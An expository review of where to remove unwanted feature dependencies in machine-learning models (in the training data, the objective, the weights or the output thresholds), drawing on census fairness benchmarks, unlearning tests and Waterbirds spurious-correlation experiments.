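# Where to remove an unwanted dependency: in the training data, the objective or the weights

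## What it means for a model to depend on a feature, and where the dependency can be removed

A machine-learning model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. The trained model depends on a feature of its input if its output changes when that feature changes. Developers want most of these dependencies. For example, a bird classifier should respond to the shape of a beak. But a loan model may also respond to an applicant's race, an image classifier may respond to the background of a photograph, and a model that scores chatbot answers may respond to their length, all of which are unwanted. The term "dependency" also covers abilities that rely on particular training material, such as a language model's knowledge of dangerous viruses.

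Researchers have tried to remove unwanted dependencies by changing the training data, changing what training optimises, and editing the finished model. Which method works depends on how the dependency arose and on what counts as removing it.

### How training creates a dependency

In the standard method, empirical risk minimisation, the developer picks a loss function ℓ that measures how wrong a prediction is. An algorithm then adjusts the model f to make the average loss over n training examples as small as possible:

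minimise (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input and yᵢ its label. The formula does not distinguish between features the developer wants and those the developer does not. Anything that helps to predict the label lowers the average loss, so the model exploits every correlation in the pooled data, as *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out. In the standard example, most photographs of cows show green pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts. A network can do well on these photographs by classifying the landscape, but it will then fail on a cow on a beach.

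In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built a version of this problem in which they controlled how well each feature predicted the label. They sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and flipped a quarter of the labels, so that the shape of the digit predicted the label only 75% of the time. They then coloured the images red or green. Colour matched the label in 80% of one training set and 90% of another. A network trained on both sets reached 87.4% accuracy on them, but only 17.1% on test images where colour matched the label 10% of the time. A network that saw the images in greyscale reached 73.0% on the test images.

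Colour in this experiment has a spurious correlation with the label, which means the link holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere. Under the strict definition in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), the spurious feature carries information about the label during training that the core feature lacks, and carries none during deployment. Arjovsky and colleagues use a looser definition that also includes correlations that reverse.

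An unwanted feature need not be spurious in either sense. If loan officers have charged non-white applicants higher interest, race predicts the rates in the training data and will still predict the rates those officers set next year. Testing the accuracy of a model that uses race on new data therefore won't reveal a fault. The objection to the model is legal and moral, and a remedy has to start with someone deciding that the model must not use race.

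### The places to intervene

A data intervention removes, rewrites, adds or reweights training examples. The developer needs the data and the means to retrain the model. To find the relevant examples, the developer also needs either labels that mark the unwanted feature or cases that break the correlation, such as cows on beaches.

An objective intervention changes what training optimises or how it applies its updates, usually by adding a penalty or constraint to the loss. Arjovsky and colleagues' method penalises a model when the best final classifier differs from one training set to another. It raised accuracy on the recoloured test digits to 66.9% but lowered accuracy on the training sets to 70.8%. Objective interventions require control of the training run, and this method also requires at least two training sets in which the strength of the spurious correlation differs.

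An internal edit changes a trained model's weights or activations, and so needs access to the weights. Activations are the numbers a network computes from a particular input, so they change with each input while the weights stay fixed. The activations in one layer can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that models sometimes encode a concept along a direction in this space, so that moving the point along the direction strengthens or weakens the concept. An editor who has examples with and without the concept can estimate the direction and subtract it. Without such examples, a sparse autoencoder may help. This separate network learns from unlabelled activations to rewrite them as a combination of a few active features, many of which a person can interpret.

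Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset, can belong to more than one of these categories. Fine-tuning on a better-balanced set of photographs is a change to the data, while fine-tuning only to suppress a single ability is an internal edit made through training.

Output adjustment changes a model's decisions without changing its internals, for instance by setting a different threshold for each group of applicants. It takes little effort to apply. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions*, note that engineers can treat the model as an opaque box, whereas adding a penalty to the objective requires an understanding of the architecture and changing the data requires close knowledge of the features. However, output adjustments typically need each person's group at the moment of decision, while many objective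 interventions need it only during training. This difference can determine which method an organisation chooses if it may not lawfully ask applicants their race. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adds that artificially altering outputs often harms the model's quality.

The fairness literature calls changes to the data pre-processing, changes to training in-processing, and changes to outputs post-processing. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) counted 341 publications, of which 123 used pre-processing, 212 in-processing and 56 post-processing, with some using more than one. The scheme has no main category for edits to a model's internals. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) mentions only a subgroup, "intra-processing", that relies on some knowledge of the classifier.

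*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) offers an argument that the place of removal hardly matters, provided that concepts are statistically independent. The paper considers the stage at which developers shape a language model's behaviour by rewarding preferred answers, and it treats the reward as a sum of terms, one for each concept that people seem to prefer. Developers remove an unwanted concept by cancelling its term. They can filter out the examples that the concept explains, prompt for the concept during training so that the prompt accounts for it, steer the activations towards it during training, or subtract a concept score from the reward. On this account, the methods differ only in where they act. But unwanted features usually have proxies, which are permitted features that correlate with them, so the independence assumption usually fails.

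### A worked example

Suppose a label y is +1 or −1, equally often, and a classifier sees three features that also take the values +1 and −1. The wanted feature c matches the label in 80% of cases, and the unwanted feature z matches it in 95%. Given the label, c and z are independent. The proxy p matches z in 90% of cases and is related to the label only through z.

The best possible classifier adds up evidence in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of +1 divided by the probability of −1. A feature that matches the label with probability q contributes ln(q/(1−q)) in favour of the value it shows. For c this is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and for z it is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. The proxy gets a weight of zero, because anyone who knows z learns nothing more from p. The score is therefore

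1.39c + 2.94z

and the classifier answers +1 when the score is positive. Whenever c and z disagree, which happens in 23% of cases, z wins. The classifier makes exactly the decisions it would make if c did not exist.

| Remedy | Weight of c | Weight of z | Weight of p | Accuracy on data like the training data | Accuracy if z comes to match the label only half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 2.94 | 0 | 95% | 50% |
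| Delete z's weight after training | 1.39 | 0 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Drop z from the data and retrain | 1.39 | none | 1.82 | 86% | 50% |
| Reweight the data until z is independent of y | 1.39 | 0 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Set a separate threshold for each value of z | 1.39 | 2.94 | 0 | 80% | 80% |

Deleting z's weight after training leaves a model that depends on c. The model doesn't use the proxy, because z was available during training and already supplied the information the proxy would have provided, so the proxy got no weight.

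Dropping z from the data and retraining gives a worse result, though it seems more thorough. The proxy p matches the label when z is right and p copies it correctly, or when z is wrong and p miscopies it, which happens in 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of cases. Its weight becomes ln(0.86/0.14) = 1.82, which is larger than the weight of c. The retrained classifier therefore follows p whenever p and c disagree, and its decisions match z in 90% of cases even though it has never seen z. Heavily penalising z's weight during training has the same result, because it pushes that weight to zero and lets the others readjust. An intervention on the objective has to penalise the link between the score and z, however that link arises.

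In *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) derive the same effect for a linear model of loan interest. A clerk sets the rate at β₀ − x₁ − z, where β₀ is a base rate, x₁ is the applicant's relative salary and z encodes race. A model trained on these rates without z learns β₀ − x₁ − r·x₂, where x₂ encodes the zip code and r is its correlation with race, so the discrimination moves to the zip code in proportion to r. They propose removing the influence of race while keeping each other feature's influence unchanged, which corresponds to deleting z's weight. The economists Pope and Sydnor (2011) had taken a similar position in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposing a way to eliminate proxy effects that keeps more accuracy than banning the contentious variables.

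Results on real data also support the warning about dropping a column, though less clearly. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) reports that removing gender from the Adult dataset left both accuracy and the disparity between the sexes almost unchanged. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) found that omitting the sensitive attribute reduced disparities somewhat in two of four public-policy problems, had no effect in one and made them slightly worse in the other.

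Reweighting removes the correlation between z and the label. Examples in which z matches the label get a weight of 0.5/0.95, about 0.53, and examples in which it does not get 0.5/0.05 = 10. In the reweighted data, z matches the label half the time, and so does p, which was linked to the label only through z. After retraining, the model's weights on z and p fall to zero, while c still matches the label 80% of the time. The method relies heavily on rare cases, since the 500 examples out of 10,000 that break the correlation carry half the total weight. Developers of image classifiers apply the same idea to groups of photographs.

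Adjusting the output also works here, but only if z is known. The scores are 4.33 and 1.55 when z is +1, and −1.55 and −4.33 when z is −1. A threshold of 2.94 when z is +1 and −2.94 when z is −1 makes every decision match c. No single threshold can do this, because the case with c = −1 and z = +1 scores higher than the case with c = +1 and z = −1.

Every remedy that makes the model base its predictions on c lowers accuracy by 15 points on data like the training data. A developer who judges remedies by this accuracy alone will prefer the original model, then the model that uses the proxy.

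Removing a dependency is harder in real networks than in the example, partly because real networks do not give each feature its own weight. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. The features' directions must then overlap, so an edit along one disturbs others. The direction an editor finds may also be only one of several places where the model represents the concept. Barez and colleagues note that researchers found a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests, but that this does not show the direction captures all of how the model represents refusal.

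The example also assumes that training learns c equally well whether or not z is present. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network that must learn whether two binary inputs differ, while an easier spurious feature also predicts the label. The spurious feature competes with the wanted one and eventually suppresses it, so deleting z from such a network would leave it with little else to predict from. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) shows that ordinary training produces models that rely on a shortcut even when a stable feature predicts the label perfectly, whereas in the log-odds classifier, a c that always matched the label would make z useless.

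### Four meanings of "removed"

A claim that a dependency is gone can mean any of four things, each with its own test.

- The behavioural test: change the feature, keep the rest of the input as it was, and see whether the decision changes.
- The probe test: train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the feature from the model's activations. The feature is gone if the probe does no better than guessing. Concept erasure, which transforms the activations until a concept is no longer readable, aims at this standard.
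- The retraining test: compare the model with one trained from scratch without the material. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) measures the average squared difference between the two models' predictions on a test set and requires it to stay below a small number ε.
- The relearning test: fine-tune the model on some of the removed material and measure how fast the ability returns, with a model that never had it as the yardstick.

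A residual dependency is any reliance that a stronger test detects after a model has passed a weaker one. The classifier retrained without z has a large one. It passes the retraining test by construction, since it never saw z. It also passes a narrow behavioural test, because it has no z input to flip. But when a tester lets p change along with z, as it would in the world, most of the classifier's decisions change too.

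For a related reason, a model can pass the retraining test and still keep an ability. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, observe that a model may handle deleted examples correctly because it generalises from similar ones that remain. They use "untraining" for removing the influence of given examples and "unlearning" for removing the whole concept those examples represent. Deleting two pictures of circles from a dataset full of circles achieves only untraining. To test for unlearning, the comparison model must have seen no circles.

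A probe can sometimes read a feature from a model's representations even though the model doesn't use that feature. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. A linear probe on BERT's final representations could identify the beginnings and ends of phrases with 85% and 83% accuracy, against about 59% for always guessing the more common answer. The researchers then erased this information by repeatedly training a probe and removing the directions it used. Word-prediction accuracy barely changed, going from 94.0% to 94.2% and 94.3%. Erasing fine-grained parts of speech cut it from 94.1% to 12.3%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 56.5%. The phrase result applies only to the last stage of the network, and the researchers suggest that earlier layers may already have used the information.

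Conversely, a failed probe does not show that the feature is absent. Shi and colleagues consider a network that stores two rarely active features in a single number, as their difference. The best linear probe recovers half the variance of each feature, however rare they are, but a decoder that also applies a cut-off at zero recovers nearly all of it when the features are rare enough. The later layers of a network contain such cut-offs, so they may still use a feature that a linear probe recovers poorly.

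A model can also behave well and still relearn an unwanted capability quickly. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs on both languages until their outputs barely differed. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the imitator learned it much faster. A randomly initialised model trained on the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, so the imitator's faster learning came from what the bilingual model's weights still held.

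Resistance to relearning does not show that a model resembles one that was never trained on the material. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) used several unlearning methods to remove one class of images from a classifier, and compared the results with ten models retrained without that class. It then trained the models on five images of the removed class and counted the passes through them until accuracy on the class reached 90%. Models treated with a method called SSD, which had reduced that accuracy to 0%, relearned the class in 25 to 35 passes, while the seven retrained models that reached 90% took 44 to 48. Models treated with another method, Amnesiac, never relearned the class within the allotted time, but their representations of its images differed greatly from those of the retrained models. The similarity was 0.087 on a scale where 1 means identical geometry, compared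 with 0.800 for a further retrained model.

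## Census predictions and race: changing the data, the training or the decision thresholds

For years, researchers tested most fairness methods for tables of personal records on UCI Adult, an extract from a 1994 survey by the US Census Bureau. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) counted more than 300 fairness papers that used the dataset and found that the income cut-off distorts the results. In 1994 about 24% of people earned over $50,000, but only 12% of Black people and 11% of women did. A model that predicts "no" for every Black person is therefore right about 88% of the time for that group. A standard logistic regression was 85% accurate overall and 91.4% accurate for Black people. Removing disparities reduced accuracy much more with a cut-off near $25,000 than with one near $50,000.

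Ding and colleagues built a replacement from the American Community Survey, which reaches about 3.5 million US households a year. The replacement has five tasks, which are to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, has public health insurance, lives at the same address as a year ago, has a job, or commutes for more than 20 minutes. The 2018 datasets for these tasks hold between 620,937 and 3,236,107 records, and each record includes the person's race. Gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, reached 79.7% accuracy on income and 65.0% on commuting.

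Since race will still predict income in next year's survey, developers who object to its effect on decisions need a criterion other than accuracy.

### Equalized odds

The criterion in most of the work below is equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed. Let Y be the true outcome, Ŷ the model's decision and A the person's group. For every pair of groups a and b, equalized odds requires

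P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

With y = 1, this equates the true positive rates, so among people who would repay a loan, each group has the same chance of getting one. With y = 0, it equates the false positive rates. The groups' overall approval rates may still differ if their repayment rates do. A rival criterion, demographic parity, requires equal approval rates regardless of outcomes. Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor when outcome rates differ by group, and that a lender can satisfy it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in another.

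Equalized odds does not test whether a model uses race. Hardt and colleagues show this with two scenarios in which race, A, is coded as +1 or −1. In one, the most accurate score adds A to another feature, such as a driving record. In the other, the most accurate score is a single feature, such as wealth, that differs between the groups, and the score does not use race directly. The outcome, the group and the score have exactly the same joint distribution in both scenarios, so no check of error rates can distinguish them. The best score that satisfies equalized odds drops A in the first scenario. In the second, it is wealth minus A, so the correction makes the output depend directly on race.

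### Reweighing, constrained training and separate thresholds

Reweighing, which Kamiran and Calders published in 2012, is a data intervention. It weights the training examples so that group and label become statistically independent. An example from group a with label y gets the weight

w(a, y) = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y)

The developer weights each training example by the share of the data that its combination of group and income would have if the two were independent, divided by its actual share. Suppose that a minority makes up 20% of the population, and that 20% of its members and 40% of everyone else earn over $50,000. High earners are then 36% of the population. High-earning minority members are 4% of the data, but would be 0.2 × 0.36 = 7.2% under independence, so each gets a weight of 1.8. Low-earning minority members each get 0.8. The developer then trains an ordinary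 model on the weighted data, in which 36% of each group are high earners.

Education differs between racial groups but, unlike the proxy in the earlier worked example, it also predicts income within each group. A model trained on reweighed data therefore still uses education, and its decisions still differ by race. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, found that reweighing often left a substantial disparity. Correlation removal, another data intervention, subtracts from each permitted feature the part that a linear regression on race predicts, so non-linear links to race remain.

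The exponentiated-gradient reduction, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced, is an objective intervention. It looks for the lowest error subject to limits on how far each group's rates may stray from the overall rates. Each limit k gets a multiplier λₖ, which acts as a price for breaking it, and the quantity to balance is

error + Σ λₖ × (violation of limit k − allowed violation)

The algorithm works as a game between two players. One picks classifiers to make this sum small, and the other picks penalties to make it large.

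1. All prices start equal. The prices for a rate that is too high and a rate that is too low cancel out, so the first classifier is an ordinary one.
2. The algorithm measures each group's true and false positive rates and raises the price of every broken limit exponentially.
3. It turns the prices into costs for individual examples. If the classifier accepts high earners from one group too rarely, rejecting them becomes relatively more expensive.
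4. It trains a new classifier on these costs and returns to step 2, until neither player could gain more than a small set amount by changing course.

Training produces a collection of classifiers, and each decision uses one of them chosen at random. Race affects the penalties used in training, but the finished classifiers do not need it as an input.

Group-specific thresholds adjust the model's output. The developer uses the finished model's scores and labelled records that include race. For each group, every possible threshold gives one pair of false and true positive rates, and these pairs trace a curve. Equalized odds requires all groups to have the same pair of rates. The curves may not intersect at a useful point, but the developer can also assign a group two thresholds and choose between them at random, which reaches any point on the straight line between the two pairs. All groups can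 reach the points that lie under every group's curve. The developer picks the one with the lowest expected loss from errors and uses the thresholds that produce it.

The group whose outcomes the score predicts worst therefore limits how accurate decisions can be for every group. Hardt and colleagues see this as an incentive to collect better data on that group. Until someone does, the other groups get less accurate decisions than the score could provide, and decisions about some people are made at random.

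### Eleven thousand models

Agarwal and colleagues compared their method with adjusting thresholds, reweighing and relabelling on four datasets, including Adult, and found that it generally matched or beat them. Adjusting thresholds left disparities indistinguishable from zero but sometimes gave a higher error rate. Hundreds of later papers reported improvements over this approach. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) argues that two mistakes had confounded such comparisons. Researchers usually set thresholds for exact equality, while the competing methods left a gap and so kept more accuracy. The competing methods also often started from a different base model, which might have been better to begin with.

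Cruz and Hardt addressed the first mistake with a linear program that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap r, where the gap is the largest difference between two groups in either error rate. They addressed the second with "unprocessing", which takes any model, including one trained under a fairness constraint, and sets each group's threshold to maximise accuracy with no limit on the gap. This gives the highest accuracy the model's scores can support, so constrained and unconstrained models can be compared.

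The study used four standard learners, namely gradient-boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. It also tested two methods that change the data (correlation removal and a method that re-encodes each record to hide race) and three that change the training objective, including exponentiated gradient. Not every method works with every learner, so the study tested 16 workable pairings plus the four learners without any intervention. Each of these 20 options ran with 50 random settings, giving 1,000 models per scenario. The 11 scenarios were five census tasks with four racial groups, the same five tasks with only Black and white people, and a smaller medical survey. The study did not test reweighing.

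In each scenario, Cruz and Hardt unprocessed all 1,000 models on validation data, selected the most accurate one without regard to fairness, and computed its best thresholds for a range of permitted disparities. On separate test data, these versions were at least as accurate as every other model at the same level of disparity, within 95% confidence intervals. The encoding method reduced disparity but also sharply reduced accuracy. Exponentiated gradient and a constrained form of boosted trees performed best among the alternatives, but exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees, while solving for thresholds usually took seconds.

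The other methods still have some value despite this result. On three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method, which was correlation removal in two cases and a variant of Agarwal and colleagues' method in the third. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computation may explain part of this. Some scenarios were also weak tests because there was little gap to remove. With only two racial groups, the best unconstrained model had a gap below 0.1 on four of the five tasks, and below 0.01 on two.

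Nagireddy, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Function Composition in Trustworthy Machine Learning*, found that adjusting thresholds often did worse than constrained training on their seven datasets. However, they judged the methods mainly by the ratio of selection rates and did not unprocess the models, so their result does not contradict Cruz and Hardt's. They also tried applying several fairness methods in sequence. When the first method had already brought a very unequal model close to parity, adding a second often biased the model against the other group.

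### When thresholds are enough

A theorem of Hardt and colleagues predicts what Cruz and Hardt found. Let R* be the ideal score, the true probability of the outcome given everything known about a person, including race. Once R* is known, the person's other details give no further information about the outcome. Someone who knows only a person's R* and group can therefore imitate any classifier that satisfies equalized odds, however it was trained, by picking another person at random with the same R* and group and applying the classifier to that person's details. The imitation has the same error rates as the original in every group. So no classifier that satisfies equalized odds can beat the best one that uses only R* and the group, which is a set of group-specific thresholds.

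Real scores only approximate R*. For a real score R, the theorem bounds the extra loss from using thresholds by

2√2 × d(R, R*)

where d is the largest difference between the two scores in the share of people above any threshold, within any group and outcome. Boosted trees trained on a million census records probably come close to R*, which is Cruz and Hardt's explanation for their result.

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs cases in which thresholds fail. In one version, group membership matches the outcome 90% of the time and a permitted feature matches it 80% of the time. A classifier trained only to minimise mistakes copies group membership and ignores the permitted feature. The only correction to its output that satisfies equalized odds gives everyone the same chance of a yes, which reduces accuracy to 50%. A classifier that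 used the permitted feature instead would have satisfied equalized odds with 80% accuracy. Thresholds succeeded in the earlier worked example because the developer had a score that combined both features, whereas here the developer has only a yes-or-no answer based on group membership.

Correcting a model after training can fail even when its full score is available. In a second case, Woodworth and colleagues limit the model to a few features or to small weights. The best model within that limit again uses only group membership, so correcting it again leaves a constant prediction. They conclude that developers must in general account for discrimination during training.

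None of the 11,000 models showed this failure, but all of them used tabular data, and Cruz and Hardt left images and text for later work. The risk is plausibly greater there, because a network can fail to learn a wanted feature when an easier one is available, as the two-layer network described earlier did. If the score lacks the information from that feature, changing the decision threshold cannot recover it.

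### The score still carries race

Adjusting the decision thresholds equalises error rates in one decision but does not change the score, as in the worked example. If a bank equalises error rates in its loan approvals this way and then uses the same score to set interest rates, the disparity will return.

Constrained training may leave more of the unwanted dependency in a model than its error rates suggest. Cruz and Hardt unprocessed income models trained with exponentiated gradient or constrained boosting, meaning they reset each group's decision threshold to maximise accuracy without a fairness constraint. The models then showed high accuracy and high disparity, similar to the unconstrained models. Training had apparently shifted the groups' scores relative to a common threshold but left the ranking of people within each group largely intact.

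A model can also produce equal outcomes while treating groups differently, if it favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another so that the two effects cancel. To test for this, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* proposes calculating how much each feature contributed to each prediction, then training a second classifier to guess the protected attribute from those contributions. If the classifier guesses better than chance, the model treats the groups differently. Researchers have tried a more demanding remedy on models that predict occupations from biographies, which is to remove the attribute from the model's internal representations.

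Using a person's race to choose the threshold is also unlawful in US employment. Section 703(l) of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which Congress added in 1991, forbids employers selecting people for jobs or promotion to adjust scores on employment-related tests, use different cut-off scores, or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The section makes no exception for adjustments meant to reduce a disparity. Yet federal guidelines treat a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it falls below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, so an employer may have to justify a gap that it is not allowed to close with separate cut-offs. Methods that use race only in training apply one cut-off to everyone and so avoid the explicit ban on different cut-offs, although the broad wording about altering results might still cover them. Exponentiated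 gradient has this practical advantage, which Cruz and Hardt's comparison does not measure.

### New populations and losses for some groups

A remedy that works on one population may not work on another. Ding and colleagues found that the effect of fairness methods on the income task varied greatly between US states. When they trained a model in one state and tested it in another, accuracy and disparity could each rise or fall. Disparity changed less from year to year than accuracy did, with or without a remedy.

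Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied one threshold-setting tool in eight evaluations, including census income, criminal justice, lending and education, and refitted the thresholds each time. The main measure was the gap in positive predictions between the most and least favoured groups. Where that gap began above 0.2, thresholds meant to reduce it narrowed it in 9 of 14 cases and widened it in the other five. On the income task, they widened it for two of three models.

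| Income model | Gap, all racial groups | Gap, groups with at least 30 test records |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.301 → 0.348 | 0.301 → 0.114 |
| Random forest | 0.290 → 0.193 | 0.276 → 0.177 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.302 → 0.373 | 0.302 → 0.078 |

The failures on income came from tiny groups. The 20,000 test records included only five Alaska Native respondents, and a group that small can produce the largest gap by chance. Excluding groups with fewer than 30 records removed four of the five failures. The fifth, in a random forest predicting students' results, came from fitting the thresholds on data the model had almost memorised. It disappeared when Narla fitted them on held-out records. Most of the apparent harm therefore came from errors in measurement or fitting, though a lender following the usual procedure would still have deployed the badly fitted thresholds.

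When the gap was already below 0.05, adjusting the thresholds widened it in three of four cases, at most from 0.009 to 0.031. These harms are small, but the correction was barely needed. Adjusting thresholds caused a different problem in consumer lending, where one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The new thresholds brought the ratio to 0.97 by raising the predicted default rate in every income quarter from under 4% to about 40%, when 20% of borrowers actually defaulted. Part of that rise came from the tool's accuracy target, which differed from the original model's, rather than from the fairness constraint.

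Even a correctly fitted remedy usually worsens results for one group. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on 32 tasks with a single protected attribute, using Adult and four other datasets but not the newer census tasks. Across the 256 combinations of method and task, the true positive rate of the disadvantaged group rose significantly in 142 and fell in 11, while that of the advantaged group fell in 130 and rose in 19. Earlier studies of images and text had found that fairness methods often lowered results for every group, but Chen and colleagues did not see that pattern in tabular data.

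The methods differed in how much the advantaged group lost relative to what the disadvantaged group gained. Reweighing raised the disadvantaged group's average true positive rate from 0.605 to 0.661, a gain of 0.056, and lowered the advantaged group's from 0.704 to 0.646, a loss of 0.058. Adjusting the outputs to equalise error rates raised the disadvantaged group's rate only to 0.631, a gain of 0.026, and lowered the advantaged group's to 0.660, a loss of 0.044. This adjustment also raised the disadvantaged group's false positive rate from 0.229 to 0.287. In these tasks a false positive is an undeserved favourable decision, which helps the person who receives it but can also harm them if, for example, they cannot repay a loan.

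Chen and colleagues also applied the best-performing method only to the disadvantaged groups, leaving everyone else's decisions as they were. Those groups kept their gains, overall accuracy stayed about the same as when the method applied to everyone, and the overall rate of favourable decisions rose by an average of 0.01. But the choice of model then depends on each person's group, so in hiring this approach would face the same legal objection as separate cut-offs.

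## Bird photographs and backgrounds: reweighting, robust training and retraining the last layer

Waterbirds is an image dataset that tests whether a classifier relies on the background. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, created it by combining photographs of birds with landscapes from another collection. The classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in the training data 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, water or land. The dataset bears on whether a network still learns the wanted feature when an easier one predicts the label almost as well, which the census comparison left open.

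| Group | Training images | Share of the data | Balancing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 0.34 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 6.51 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 21.41 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 1.13 |

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images but wrong on every image in the two small groups. Average accuracy hides this failure, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Sagawa and colleagues started with ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on a large general collection of photographs, and trained it further on Waterbirds using empirical risk minimisation, or ordinary training. Its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group.

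### Reweighting and subsampling

Group reweighting multiplies the loss on each image by a weight that depends on the image's group:

minimise (1/n) Σ w(gᵢ) × ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where w(g) = n / (4 × n_g)

Here n is the 4,795 training images, gᵢ is the group of image i and n_g is the size of group g. The largest group gets 4,795 / (4 × 3,498) = 0.34 and the smallest gets 4,795 / (4 × 56) = 21.4. Each group then carries a quarter of the total weight, so the background no longer predicts the label. One waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. (The fairness formula for census records would give it 14.7, because that formula preserves the overall shares of the two kinds of bird.)

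Subsampling reaches the same balance by discarding images. The developer keeps all 56 waterbirds on land and draws 56 images at random from each of the other three groups, which leaves 224 images and discards 95% of the data. In the main comparison in *Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026), subsampling and reweighting both reached 75% accuracy on the minority groups, though the network was smaller and had not been pretrained.

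Reweighting worked perfectly in the three-feature example at the start because that classifier could not fit every case. A large network can fit all 4,795 training images with near-zero loss, and multiplying so small a loss by 21 changes little. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, note that weighted training of such networks tends to reach the same solution as plain training. Reweighting therefore needs regularisation, meaning any measure that stops the network from fitting its training data perfectly.

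Equal group totals are not necessarily the best target either. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) calculated a weight for every image from its similarity to a reference set of minority-group images. The weights averaged 0.31 for landbirds on land, 6.32 for landbirds on water, 10.19 for waterbirds on land and 1.87 for waterbirds on water. Waterbirds on land received about 12% of the total weight, instead of the 25% they would get with equal totals, and the resulting model still reached 90.9% accuracy on its worst group. Weights also varied within groups. A waterbird in front of a mixed background of land and water got more weight than one on open water, because its background is a weaker clue to the type of bird.

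### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, changes the objective. It replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

minimise max over g of L_g(f)

where L_g is the average loss on group g. This is equivalent to preparing for the worst possible mixture of the four groups, because the worst mixture always consists entirely of the worst group. In practice, training adjusts a set of group weights q as it goes:

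1. Every group starts with q_g = 1/4.
2. After each batch of images, the algorithm multiplies q_g by exp(η × L_g), where η is a small step size, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. It updates the network to lower the weighted loss Σ q_g × L_g, then returns to step 2.

With η = 0.01, if one group's loss stays 1 unit above another's, its weight relative to the other's grows by a factor of 2.7 every 100 batches. The exponentiated-gradient method for census models raises its penalties in the same way.

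Sagawa and colleagues found that this objective often fails by itself. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender, plain training and group DRO both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. Both networks had fitted nearly every training image, so group DRO had almost no loss left to reduce, even on the worst training group. Regularisation changed the result, as their Waterbirds figures show.

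| Training on Waterbirds | Worst group, plain training | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, trained until convergence | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Penalty on large weights, 10,000 times the default | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Training stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% |

A regularised network cannot fit every training image, so the objective determines which images it gets wrong. This is why the strong penalty helped group DRO but hurt plain training. Under that penalty, accuracy on the worst training group was only 35.7% with plain training, which fitted the common images at the expense of the rare ones, and 97.5% with group DRO.

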